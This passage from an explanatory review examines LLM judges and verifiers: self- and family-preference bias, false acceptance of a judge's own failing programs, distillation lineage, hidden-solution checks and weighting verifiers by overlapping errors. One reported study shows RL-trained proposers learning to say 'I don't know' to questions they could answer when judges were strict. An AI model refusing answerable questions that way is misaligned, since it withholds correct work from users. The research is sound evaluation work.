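Newer models also favour answers from their own model family. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered 620 questions from practising physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model had written them. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did. All eight judges favoured their own answers, by between 0.32 places (Qwen 3.8 27B) and 2.94 places (GPT-5.6 Sol).

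Judges also placed their family's two answers an average of 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. That average includes a judge's own answers, so the paper doesn't separate family preference from self-preference. But the two published averages are enough for a rough separation. Let *a* be how many places higher a judge ranks its own answer than unrelated judges do, and *b* the same for its relative's answer. The relative is one of the seven other judges in the 1.22 figure, so

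(*a* + *b*)/2 = 1.27

*a* − *b*/7 = 1.22

The solution is about 1.4 for *a* and 1.2 for *b*, so on average these judges favoured a related model's answers nearly as much as their own.

These lifts measure disagreement with other judges, not error. If GPT models share a preference for a certain kind of answer, they will probably write answers of that kind, and a GPT judge will rank those answers highly even if it gives no extra credit to its own family. Ansari and colleagues had not finished the physicians' review, which could show whether the judges' own rankings or the outside rankings are closer to clinical opinion.

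Not every model favours its own answers. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had 20 models choose between their own answers and others of about the same quality. They recorded how often each judge chose its own answer regardless of the order in which the pair was shown. They then subtracted a baseline, which was how often the judge chose a given answer when both answers came from other models. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine disfavoured them and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74% of pairs, against a baseline of 43%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19%, against a baseline of 42%.

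Scores from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro determined which answers counted as equally good. If those two models overrated Claude's answers, a fair Claude judge would seem biased against its own answers. This might explain some of the negative results, but it can't easily explain why the effect varies so much in both directions.

### False acceptance of a judge's own programs

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested self-preference on tasks with right answers. Twelve models wrote programs for 177 problems, and each model judged whether every program met a series of requirements, one for each unit test. Running the programs showed which tests they passed, so the false-accept rate here is the share of failed tests that a judge marked as passed.

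GPT-5 had a low false-accept rate except on its own programs:

| Author of the program | Failed tests that GPT-5 accepted |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% |
| GPT-oss-120B | about 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | about 6% |
| Qwen3-235B | about 2% |
| Average of the ten models from other families | 1.9% |

GPT-oss-120B also comes from OpenAI, but GPT-5 accepted its failed programs about as often as Claude's. This looks much more like self-preference than family preference. The paper reports that GPT-5 was 11.9 times as likely to accept failed programs from its own family as from unrelated models, but this matches the paper's other figures only if the family average includes GPT-5's own programs. For GPT-oss-120B alone, the ratio is about 3.7.

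Strong models' mistakes are harder to catch, which may account for some of the gap. To control for this, Pombal and colleagues looked at 209 tests that both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed. GPT-5 was still 5.5 times as likely to accept its own failures as Claude's, with a 95% interval of 3.1 to 12.8. That interval is probably too narrow, because it treats tests as independent even when they check the same faulty program.

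The size of the effect depended on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 30% of its own failed outputs and 17% of those from unrelated models, while the rates for Gemma 3 27B were almost equal, at 52% and 51%. Qwen3-235B was slightly stricter with its own outputs. The effect was also much smaller on requirements that are easy to check, such as avoiding commas, where only two of the 12 judges were significantly more lenient with their own outputs.

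### Which explanation fits the results?

Uncertainty explains most of the unearned votes in the study by Roytburg and colleagues. It affects a judge's verdicts no matter who wrote the answers, so it isn't a bias towards familiar outputs. But it can't explain why GPT-5 judged its own programs so differently from Claude's on tests that both had failed.

Shared wrong beliefs are a better explanation for those programs. If GPT-5 misreads a problem when writing a program, it may misread it the same way when judging the program, and the faulty code will then look correct. The models in the study by Jin and colleagues probably repeated their misreadings of medical images in this way.

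Roytburg and colleagues provide a partial test. In one version of their control, the other model's answer was not just wrong but the same wrong answer the judge had given. If belief in that answer were the only cause, the judge should treat the two responses alike. Eight of 11 judges showed no preference for their own version. But Llama-3.3-70B and the two largest Qwen2.5 models still favoured their own by 8 to 13 points, so something in the text besides the final answer must have mattered. It could have been the wording, or mistaken steps that the judge found convincing. (The overall figures in this comparison don't quite match those in the paper's main results, so small differences shouldn't be given much weight.)

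Awuni and colleagues found evidence that familiar wording contributes to the bias. They recorded the probability that each judge assigned to the text of each answer. Per token (a word or part of a word), text from the judge's own family was about twice as probable on average as text from other families. When they held quality, length and other features fixed, an answer from the judge's family had 1.35 times the odds of support of an answer from another family. When they also held the text's probability fixed, this ratio fell to 1.12. The regression coefficient for family, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio, fell from 0.299 to 0.116, or by 61%.

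This result does not establish that familiarity causes 61% of family preference, because clear writing may be both easier to predict and better, and the measure covers only the first 400 characters of each answer. A proper test would change how predictable an answer is without changing its quality. Still, a related model's wording is probably familiar to the judge, so the result fits the ranking study, in which judges favoured related models' answers nearly as much as their own.

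Familiar wording explains the programming results less well than the medical ones. Pombal and colleagues looked at the quarter of outputs that were most predictable to each of nine open models. In programming, judges were still about 1.5 times as likely to accept their own failed tests as those of unrelated models. For medical answers, the corresponding ratio was only 1.03.

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten models each chose 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, so that no model would be judging its own wording. All ten then scored the selections on a seven-point scale. The models had recognizable tastes, and a simple classifier could identify which one had made a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. After adjusting for the quality of the selections and how strict each judge was,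 judges seemed to favour their own selections by 0.18 points. But two judges gave nearly every selection the same scores, and without them the effect was 0.003 points.

The paper treats this as evidence against familiarity as the cause, because a model's own selections should be familiar to it. But the models all selected sentences from the same list, so no model had written the wording. If judges mainly favour familiar wording, we would expect self-preference to disappear here.

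Judges may also favour their own work because they recognize it. When the nine open models correctly identified a failing program as their own, they were 1.9 times as likely to accept it as they were to accept a failing program from an unrelated model. When they didn't recognize their own program, the ratio was 0.7. But recognition may not be the cause, since a model could claim a program as its own because the code looks right to it.

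When Ansari and colleagues revealed the authors' names, self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places. Judges therefore favour their own answers even when they aren't told which are theirs, so hiding the names isn't enough to prevent the bias. They may still recognize their own style.

In a different experiment, Chae and colleagues showed judges a selection and described it either as "your own selection" or as the work of another language model. Selections described as the judge's own scored an average of 0.43 points higher on the seven-point scale, whether or not the description was true. Real authorship had no detectable effect once the selections were matched for quality. All ten judges favored selections described as their own, but GPT-5.5 mainly marked down work attributed to others, while Claude Opus 4.7 mainly marked up work attributed to itself.

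Labels also affected the scores of research proposals, but the effect on overall quality was smaller, at 0.20 points on a ten-point scale. Proposals described as the judge's own even got slightly lower scores for feasibility. These results may differ from the medical study's because the label "your own" is explicit, whereas a model that sees a name like GPT-5.6 Sol may not recognize the name as its own.

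The results suggest that the cause depends on the task. When judges choose between acceptable answers, familiar wording is the most likely cause, and its effect could easily extend to a whole model family. Shared wrong beliefs better explain why a judge accepts its own faulty program. Explicit recognition can add to either effect but isn't necessary for either.

### The same error in someone else's text

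*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether models correct an error less often when it appears in their own output. The experiment inserted the same error into either the user's message or the model's own unfinished answer. On average, models missed 64.5% of the errors in their own answers that they had caught in the user's message. At that rate, a model that caught 80 of 100 errors in a user's message would catch only about 28 of them in its own answer.

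The model has the same weights in both cases, so the gap must come from the context. The model is often able to find the error but doesn't do so while continuing its own answer. Tsui also found that adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of the gap, which would be surprising if the models lacked the knowledge to find it.

This suggests a remedy that doesn't require another model family. A developer can start a new session with the same model, present the trace as someone else's work, and ask the model to look for faults. Chae and colleagues' experiment also suggests that describing a trace as the model's own would make the verifier more lenient. However, continuing an answer is a different task from judging a finished one, so the 64.5% figure doesn't predict how much a new session would lower a verifier's false-accept rate.

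Asking the judge to reason for longer reduces the bias less reliably. Roytburg and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning raised Qwen2.5-7B's preference for its own answers on mathematics from 9 points to 19, but on MMLU it changed a 10-point preference for its own answers into a 5-point preference for others'. Pombal and colleagues found that more reasoning effort made GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 slightly more accurate judges of simple instructions but no less biased.

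A new session can't remove every cause of self-preference. The judges in the medical and programming studies saw finished answers without being told they had written any of them, and many still favoured their own. A model that misreads a problem may misread it again in a new session, and its own wording will still be familiar to it.

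## When is a verifier from another family the better choice?

On average, a verifier from another family seems to share slightly fewer of the proposer's mistakes, but individual verifiers differ by much more than that. A developer with some labelled outputs from the proposer can run each candidate verifier on them and choose the one with the highest ratio of true-accept rate to false-accept rate, *t*/*f*. When a verifier accepts an output, the odds that the output is correct are multiplied by this ratio.

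### Three candidates for one proposer

Suppose a proposer writes 1,000 outputs, of which 600 are correct, and the developer has three verifiers to choose from:

| Verifier | *t* | *f* | Correct accepted | Wrong accepted | Accuracy | Precision | *t*/*f* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same family | 0.95 | 0.40 | 570 | 160 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 2.4 |
| Another family, strong | 0.80 | 0.20 | 480 | 80 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 4.0 |
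| Another family, weak | 0.75 | 0.45 | 450 | 180 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 1.7 |

The same-family verifier has the highest accuracy by one percentage point, but 22% of the outputs it accepts are wrong, compared with 14% for the strong cross-family verifier. The weak cross-family verifier is worse than the same-family verifier on every measure, so a developer who switched families without testing the new verifier could easily lose precision.

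If the two error rates stay fixed, *t*/*f* ranks the verifiers in the same order whatever the proposer's accuracy, but ranking them by their own accuracy can give a different order as the proposer's accuracy changes. With 30% of outputs correct, the strong cross-family verifier would judge 80% of outputs correctly and the same-family verifier 70.5%. With 90% correct, the cross-family verifier would still judge 80% correctly, but the same-family verifier would judge 91.5% correctly.

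The strong cross-family verifier is more precise, but it accepts only 560 outputs, compared with 730 for the same-family verifier. If the system can resample, it needs about 1.8 attempts per accepted output with the cross-family verifier instead of 1.4, which is usually a minor drawback. If it can't resample, the same-family verifier accepts 90 more correct outputs and 80 more wrong ones, so the cross-family verifier is the better choice only if a wrong output does more than about 1.1 times as much harm as a correct one does good.

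When verifiers return scores, *t*/*f* also depends on the threshold. To compare them fairly, the developer has to set each threshold so that the verifiers accept the same share of correct outputs. If the same-family verifier were made stricter until it accepted 80% of correct outputs, its false-accept rate might fall below 0.20. The comparison also needs enough labels. Ratios of 2.4 and 4.0 are only about two standard errors apart with 200 labelled outputs, and nearly three apart with 400.

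Recent frontier models don't necessarily reach the higher of these ratios. In *Trust but Verify*, Gemini 3.1 Pro questioned GPT-5.5 about its answers to 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test covering many subjects. GPT-5.5 got 45.6% of the questions right. Of its answers, 52% passed with high confidence, and 59.0% of those were right. Those figures imply a *t* of about 0.67, an *f* of about 0.39 and a ratio of 1.7, the same as for the weak verifier above. On the 25 engineering questions, a small sample, the answers that passed were right less often than the rest (31% against 56%). No GPT model checked the same answers, so we can't tell whether using a verifier from another family helped.

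### Reasons to stay within the family

The strongest verifier available may be from the same family as the proposer, especially if the proposer is a small model and its developer also makes a large one. Gorbett and Jana (2026) provide some evidence on this in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, although they interpret it differently.

Their method runs the verifier on the proposer's answer and records the probability it assigns to each token, rather than asking it for a verdict. Cross-model perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of those probabilities. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02, the geometric mean is 0.1 and the perplexity is 10. High perplexity means the verifier gave the tokens low probabilities on average, which suggests a mistake. A companion measure, cross-model entropy, records how uncertain the verifier was at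 each position, regardless of which token the proposer wrote.

Across 15 pairs of small models on MMLU, cross-model perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the proposer's own entropy. It didn't help more when the verifier was much more accurate than the proposer, so Gorbett and Jana conclude that diversity between models drives the signal on that test. But their results also include larger relatives of two proposers, and these can be compared with an unrelated model of similar size. The table gives the AUROC of cross-model perplexity, with the verifier's own accuracy in brackets:

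| Proposer and test | Larger relative | Unrelated model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-1B, MMLU | 0.817 (62%) | 0.786 (72%) |
| Llama-1B, trivia without a source text | 0.938 (67%) | 0.738 (59%) |
| Llama-1B, grade-school arithmetic | 0.653 (61%) | 0.652 (90%) |
| Qwen-0.5B, MMLU | 0.841 (72%) | 0.749 (62%) |
| Qwen-0.5B, trivia with a source text | 0.816 (65%) | 0.616 (43%) |
| Qwen-0.5B, trivia without a source text | 0.793 (59%) | 0.776 (67%) |
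| Qwen-0.5B, grade-school arithmetic | 0.664 (90%) | 0.644 (61%) |

The verifier from the proposer's own family did at least as well as the one from another family in all seven comparisons, including three in which it was the less accurate model. A same-family verifier may assign higher probability to the proposer's usual wording, so that its surprise depends more on the content. This can't be the whole explanation, because an MMLU answer is a single token. The table covers only two proposers, both small and now old, so it is weak evidence that same-family verifiers are better, but it counts against the idea that surprise works as a signal only when the verifier comes from a different family.

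Control over the weights is another reason for a developer to use its own model as the verifier. The developer can fine-tune it on the proposer's mistakes and read the proposer's internal states, which gave Balaji the best of his three main verifiers. A closed model from another company usually allows neither. The survey *Knowledge Augmented Complex Problem Solving with Large Language Models* (2025) also cites work in which a single model trained for both generation and verification outperformed separate models.

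A hospital or a company with unreleased code may have data that cannot leave the organisation, so it cannot send every trace to an outside provider. It can still use a verifier from another family by running an open-weight model on its own machines, if a good enough one exists.

### When can a model check itself?

Sometimes the proposer is the only model available to verify its answers. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) tests when this self-verification is useful. Five open models with about 1 to 8 billion parameters answered multiple-choice questions, and each then judged whether its own answer was correct. The probability it assigned to "True" was the answer's score.

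Phalod compared this with two scores that need no extra question. Both use the log-probability that the model gives to the text of an option, either averaged over its tokens or summed. ARC-Challenge consists of difficult science questions, while TruthfulQA is built around common misconceptions. These are the AUROCs for the two largest models:

| Model and test | Averaged | Summed | Asking the model |
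|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC-Challenge | 0.555 | 0.753 | 0.886 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TruthfulQA | 0.593 | 0.742 | 0.667 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, ARC-Challenge | 0.511 | 0.533 | 0.463 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, TruthfulQA | 0.614 | 0.578 | 0.494 |

For Qwen on the science questions, self-verification was clearly worth the extra step. With errors tolerated in 10% of accepted answers, the model could answer 46% of the questions using self-verification, compared with 33% using the summed score. On TruthfulQA the summed score was better, and for the DeepSeek model, self-verification was no better than guessing on either test. Phalod suggests that self-verification may catch a slip in a model's reasoning but not a falsehood the model has learned, and stresses that two such different tests can't establish this.

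The Qwen result may make self-verification look better than it is. The models picked the option with the highest average log-probability, and Qwen got only 60% of the science questions right this way. Some of its mistakes probably came from this method, and a model can easily reject an answer it would never have given if asked directly. Answers were picked separately using the summed score, so the columns don't cover exactly the same mistakes. Phalod tested no other model as the verifier, so the study shows when self-verification is informative but not when it is better than using another model.

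A developer who stays within the family can still make the verifier more independent of the proposer. The easiest way is to run the verifier in a fresh context. This helps a model detect errors that it would miss while continuing its own answer, but it leaves the model's knowledge unchanged.

A separate checkpoint, saved before the proposer's latest training, is a little more independent of the proposer. That training can't have affected it, and it stays fixed as the proposer changes. But it has the same pretraining, and a proposer trained against it can still learn to exploit its weaknesses.

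Training a verifier separately on labelled verdicts changes the most, because the verifier can learn which faults to look for, as a Qwen model did in the tests with empty responses. But this training needs labels and is unlikely to supply much of the knowledge that both models lack. The same *t*/*f* test applies to all three options and to a verifier from another company.

### When a different brand isn't a different lineage

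A verifier from a different company may also be less independent than it seems. Developers often use distillation, which trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model, and the teacher can come from another company. *Who Taught You That?* (Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues, 2025), cited by Kuai and colleagues, found that students' outputs often contain traces that identify the teacher. Traces of a teacher's style don't prove that the student misses the same errors, but a verifier distilled from the proposer is a poor choice for an independent check.

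Shared synthetic data is harder to trace, because several developers may train on text from the same models without either company's model being the other's student. Kuai and colleagues looked for signs of common influence in the mistakes of 18 models from six families. They estimated how likely each model was to fail a question of a given difficulty, then measured how often two models failed together beyond what those estimates predict:

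excess = average of easiness × (1 if both fail, otherwise 0, minus *p*₁*p*₂)

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two models' estimated chances of failing, and easiness is the share of the other models that answered correctly. Suppose 90% of the other models get a question right and the two models each have a 10% chance of failing. If both fail, the question adds 0.9 × 0.99, or 0.89, to the total. If both fail on a question that only 10% of the others get right, and each had a 90% chance of failing, the question adds 0.02.

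The study found strong links within families, particularly among Llama models, but also significant links between models from different companies. The linked models included GPT-5, Claude 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o. Shared synthetic data would explain this, but so would similar web text or training methods, and the study doesn't identify the cause.

These links also predicted where three judges were too generous, with a correlation of about 0.5. Generosity here means how far a judge's precision on one proposer fell below its overall precision. A less accurate proposer lowers precision even if the judge's error rates stay the same, so differences in proposer accuracy may explain some of the correlation.

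The most direct evidence that lineage affects judges is preference leakage, where a judge favours models trained on data that the judge wrote. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that each judge was clearly biased towards its own student. The bias was stronger for smaller students and for some types of question, and it was especially hard to detect on subjective questions. A GPT judge could therefore give undue credit to a proposer built on Llama but trained on GPT's answers, even though their family labels differ.

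A later study, *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), didn't find this effect. It fine-tuned Qwen and Granite models as dental hygiene coaches, and Claude wrote a larger share of the text in the larger training sets. If Claude Sonnet 5.5 favoured models trained on Claude's text, the scores it gave them should have risen relative to GPT-6.1 Sol's as that share grew. No measure of quality changed in the predicted direction for both models. This is evidence against a bias that grows with the amount of Claude's text, but the study would have missed a bias that was already at full strength with the smallest set.

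The two results are compatible if leakage matters mostly for subjective questions. Both concern how judges rate student models, and neither gives a false-accept rate. Still, it makes sense to check what a verifier and a proposer were trained on before treating them as unrelated, though for many commercial models only the company knows.

### Hiding the solution from the verifier

A verifier can also be more independent if it doesn't see the proposer's reasoning. Suppose a problem asks for the sum of the divisors of 12, and the solution leaves out 12, adding 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 to get 16. A check written from that solution may add the same five numbers and confirm the mistake, while a check written from the problem alone is more likely to include 12 and reject the answer.

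Alwani and Wang built a verifier on this principle in *Cross-Family Symbolic Verification for Contamination-Robust Selective Prediction on LLM Math Reasoning* (ICML 2026). They first tested having one model write both a solution and the assertions that check it. On MATH-500, 13.8% of wrong answers passed these checks, and the rate rose from 1.4% on the easiest level to 30.8% on the hardest.

In their own system, a large model from another family is given only the problem and writes a short program that tests answers using a symbolic mathematics library. The program runs in isolation. A filter that needs no answer key is meant to catch faulty programs, and an answer passes only if programs from several models accept it. The system accepted 171 of 498 answers (34.3%), and all 171 were correct. The 95% interval for precision is 97.9% to 100%.

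The system is much less useful on new problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce 54.6% of MATH-500 word for word, so Alwani and Wang also tested the system on competitions held after the proposer's training data ended. There it accepted only 3% to 12% of answers, all of them correct. Low coverage can be appropriate, because a perfect verifier would accept only 10% of the answers from a proposer that is right 10% of the time. But 12% of a set of 125 problems is only 15 answers, and having all 15 correct is compatible with an error rate of up to 22%. At the same coverage on these problems, the system did about as well as one process reward model, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM, and twice as well as another, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B.

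The change of family can't be credited with the whole improvement, because the system also differs from the same-model checks in the size of the model that writes the program, in hiding the solution, in the filter and in the agreement rule. An experiment to separate the effects of family and hiding would need four versions, with a same-family and a cross-family model of similar ability each writing checks with and without the solution in view. Hiding the solution prevents a check from copying its mistakes. A change of family could help when a model would repeat a mistake even without seeing the solution, such as leaving a number out of the list of that number's divisors both times.

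In Gorbett and Jana's experiments, hiding the proposer's answer improved verifiers without any change of family. The same verifiers were used in two ways. In one, the verifier read the proposer's answer and judged whether it was correct. In the other, it answered the question itself, and a program compared the two answers. The average AUROC was higher with the second method, rising from 0.60 to 0.90 on grade-school arithmetic and from 0.52 to 0.76 on MMLU. Working through the steps could explain some of the gain in arithmetic, but not on MMLU, where answers were at most five tokens long. When Qwen-7B checked the arithmetic of a smaller model from its own family, the AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.97.

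In a 2026 study with seven benchmarks, Ning Liu reports a similar advantage from having models solve problems instead of scoring answers. Separately trained models each solved the problem once, and their agreement picked out correct answers far better than a model scoring its own candidates. On competition mathematics, it did as well as a perfect selector. The comparison with self-scoring changes both the models and the method, so, as with the symbolic verifier, it is unclear which change produced the advantage.

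Verifying an answer by solving the problem again requires final answers that a program can compare and a verifier that can solve the problem. It also fails when the second attempt repeats the first mistake, which happened in most cases when Jin and colleagues had models look again at medical images they had misread. For that kind of error, using a different model or a source of evidence other than a language model is more promising than hiding the first answer from the verifier.

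### Pairing and weighting verifiers by measured overlap

Family may be only a rough guide to shared mistakes, so a developer can instead measure how much models' mistakes overlap and choose verifiers by that. *Beyond Self-Checking* (ICLR 2026) measured this overlap for nine frontier models on Humanity's Last Exam and found a correlation of 0.77 within families and 0.54 across them. It sends each model's output to verifiers that have a low correlation with that model. The gap between the two correlations is much larger than the panel studies found.

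Suppose that these are correlations between records of right and wrong answers, and that each model fails 55% of the questions. A model from the same family would then fail 90% of the questions that the first model fails. A model from another family would be a better partner, but it would still fail 79% of them.

The full system answered 52.15% of 1,369 questions correctly, 7.41 points more than the best single model. Most of that gain doesn't depend on the choice of verifier, because picking among the models' answers by confidence already gives 4.49 points. The remaining 2.92 points, about 40 questions, come from cross-checking, pairing and a final step that combines sound parts of different answers. The final step correctly answered three questions that every model had failed. How much the pairing contributed by itself is unclear.

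A developer who has benchmark results but no verdicts can reasonably shortlist verifiers by low correlation. But the correlation may be low only because the verifier is weak, so the final choice should rest on *t*/*f*.

A developer who uses several verifiers also has to decide how much weight to give each one. Suppose verifier A is right 80% of the time, B and C are each right 70% of the time, and correct and wrong outputs are equally common. A accepts an output, while B and C reject it. If the three were independent, the odds that the output is correct would be 4 × (3/7) × (3/7), or 0.73, so the system should reject it. But if C always repeats B's verdict, C adds no information, so the odds are 4 × (3/7), or 1.7, and the system should accept it. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* proves that such reversals can happen even when every judge's individual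 accuracy is known, and develops models that allow for the dependence.

Kuai and colleagues tried a simpler correction. The weight of each verifier is proportional to

accuracy<sup>*κ*</sup> × exp(−*η*₁ × overlap with the other verifiers − *η*₂ × overlap with the proposer)

where *κ*, *η*₁ and *η*₂ are constants chosen on labelled data. With *η*₂ = 1, a verifier whose overlap with the proposer is 0.7 gets about half the weight of an equally good one with no overlap.

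They tested this with three judges, GPT-5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B, using 500 questions to set the weights and 500 others to measure the result:

| Method | Accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.847 | 0.870 |
| Weights based on accuracy alone | 0.881 | 0.891 |
| Weights based on accuracy and overlap | 0.882 | 0.896 |

Almost all of the improvement comes from giving better judges more weight, probably because two weaker judges can no longer outvote GPT-5 so easily. Accounting for overlap between judges added 0.1 points of accuracy and 0.5 points of precision. It might help more in a panel with more judges or several closely related ones.

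Learning these weights takes labels, but *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap* combines many weak verifiers without fine-tuning on labelled answers. It found that simply averaging them was unreliable, while its weighted combination closed an average of 14.5% of the gap between what the proposer could generate and what the system could select. A small model trained to imitate the combination kept 98.2% of the benefit using a tiny fraction of the compute.

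### When the verdicts train the proposer

Weighting verifiers differently cannot correct a mistake that they all make. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, found such a mistake in judges from several companies and traced its effect on models trained with the judges' verdicts. The proposers, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, learned either to answer factual questions or to say "I don't know". An accepted answer received a reward of 1, a rejected answer 0, and "I don't know" 0.5.

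With ordinary thresholds, the judges accepted so many wrong answers that the proposers learned to answer everything. So Yue and Vance made the judges stricter, and the proposers then stopped answering a whole category of questions they knew. At the strictest setting, where a judge accepted 35% of the untrained proposer's answers, Llama refused to name 89% to 98% of the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, that it had named correctly before. Llama hadn't forgotten them, because when the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital for 95% of those it had refused to name.

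A few false rejections caused this. Only 12 of the 750 training questions had correct answers about former capitals, and the strict judges rejected most of them. In a version with slightly more lenient verdicts, changing those 12 verdicts by hand from accept to reject raised Llama's refusals on new questions from 5% to 90%.

Changing the judge's family didn't help, because four judges from different companies rejected many of the same correct answers. When one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time. (This figure would be 50% if each judge independently rejected half of the correct answers.) Even with a majority vote of five judges, the two proposers lost 85% and 95% of the category. The Qwen judge did the most damage to both the Qwen and Llama proposers, so there is no sign of a family effect.

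Two other sources of reward worked much better. One was Claude Sonnet 5.5, a far stronger judge. The other was the proposer itself, with a reward for giving the answer that most of its own samples had agreed on before training. The rewards below are averages over both proposers and three sets of new questions, recalculated with the true answers and scaled so that 100 means every answer is right:

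| Source of the training reward | True reward | Former capitals refused, Qwen | Former capitals refused, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 66.7 | – | – |
| Answer key | 70.1 | 0% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 71.9 | 0% | 0% |
| Proposer's own earlier votes | 69.9 | 9% | 11% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, accepting 50% | 68.3 | 15% | 88% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, accepting 35% | 66.0 | 82% | 98% |

(These averages leave out some runs that ended with the proposer answering "I don't know" to every question.)

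For this task, a judge about the proposer's size was a worse teacher than the proposer's own earlier votes, even when the judge came from another family. The votes work because the proposer's outputs already contain rough information about which of its answers are reliable, so training only has to teach it to abstain on the others. But the votes would reward a mistake that the proposer makes consistently, so they can't replace a verifier where such mistakes are common. Sonnet's two-point advantage over the votes is better explained by its strength than by its family, since the smaller judges from other families didn't have that advantage.
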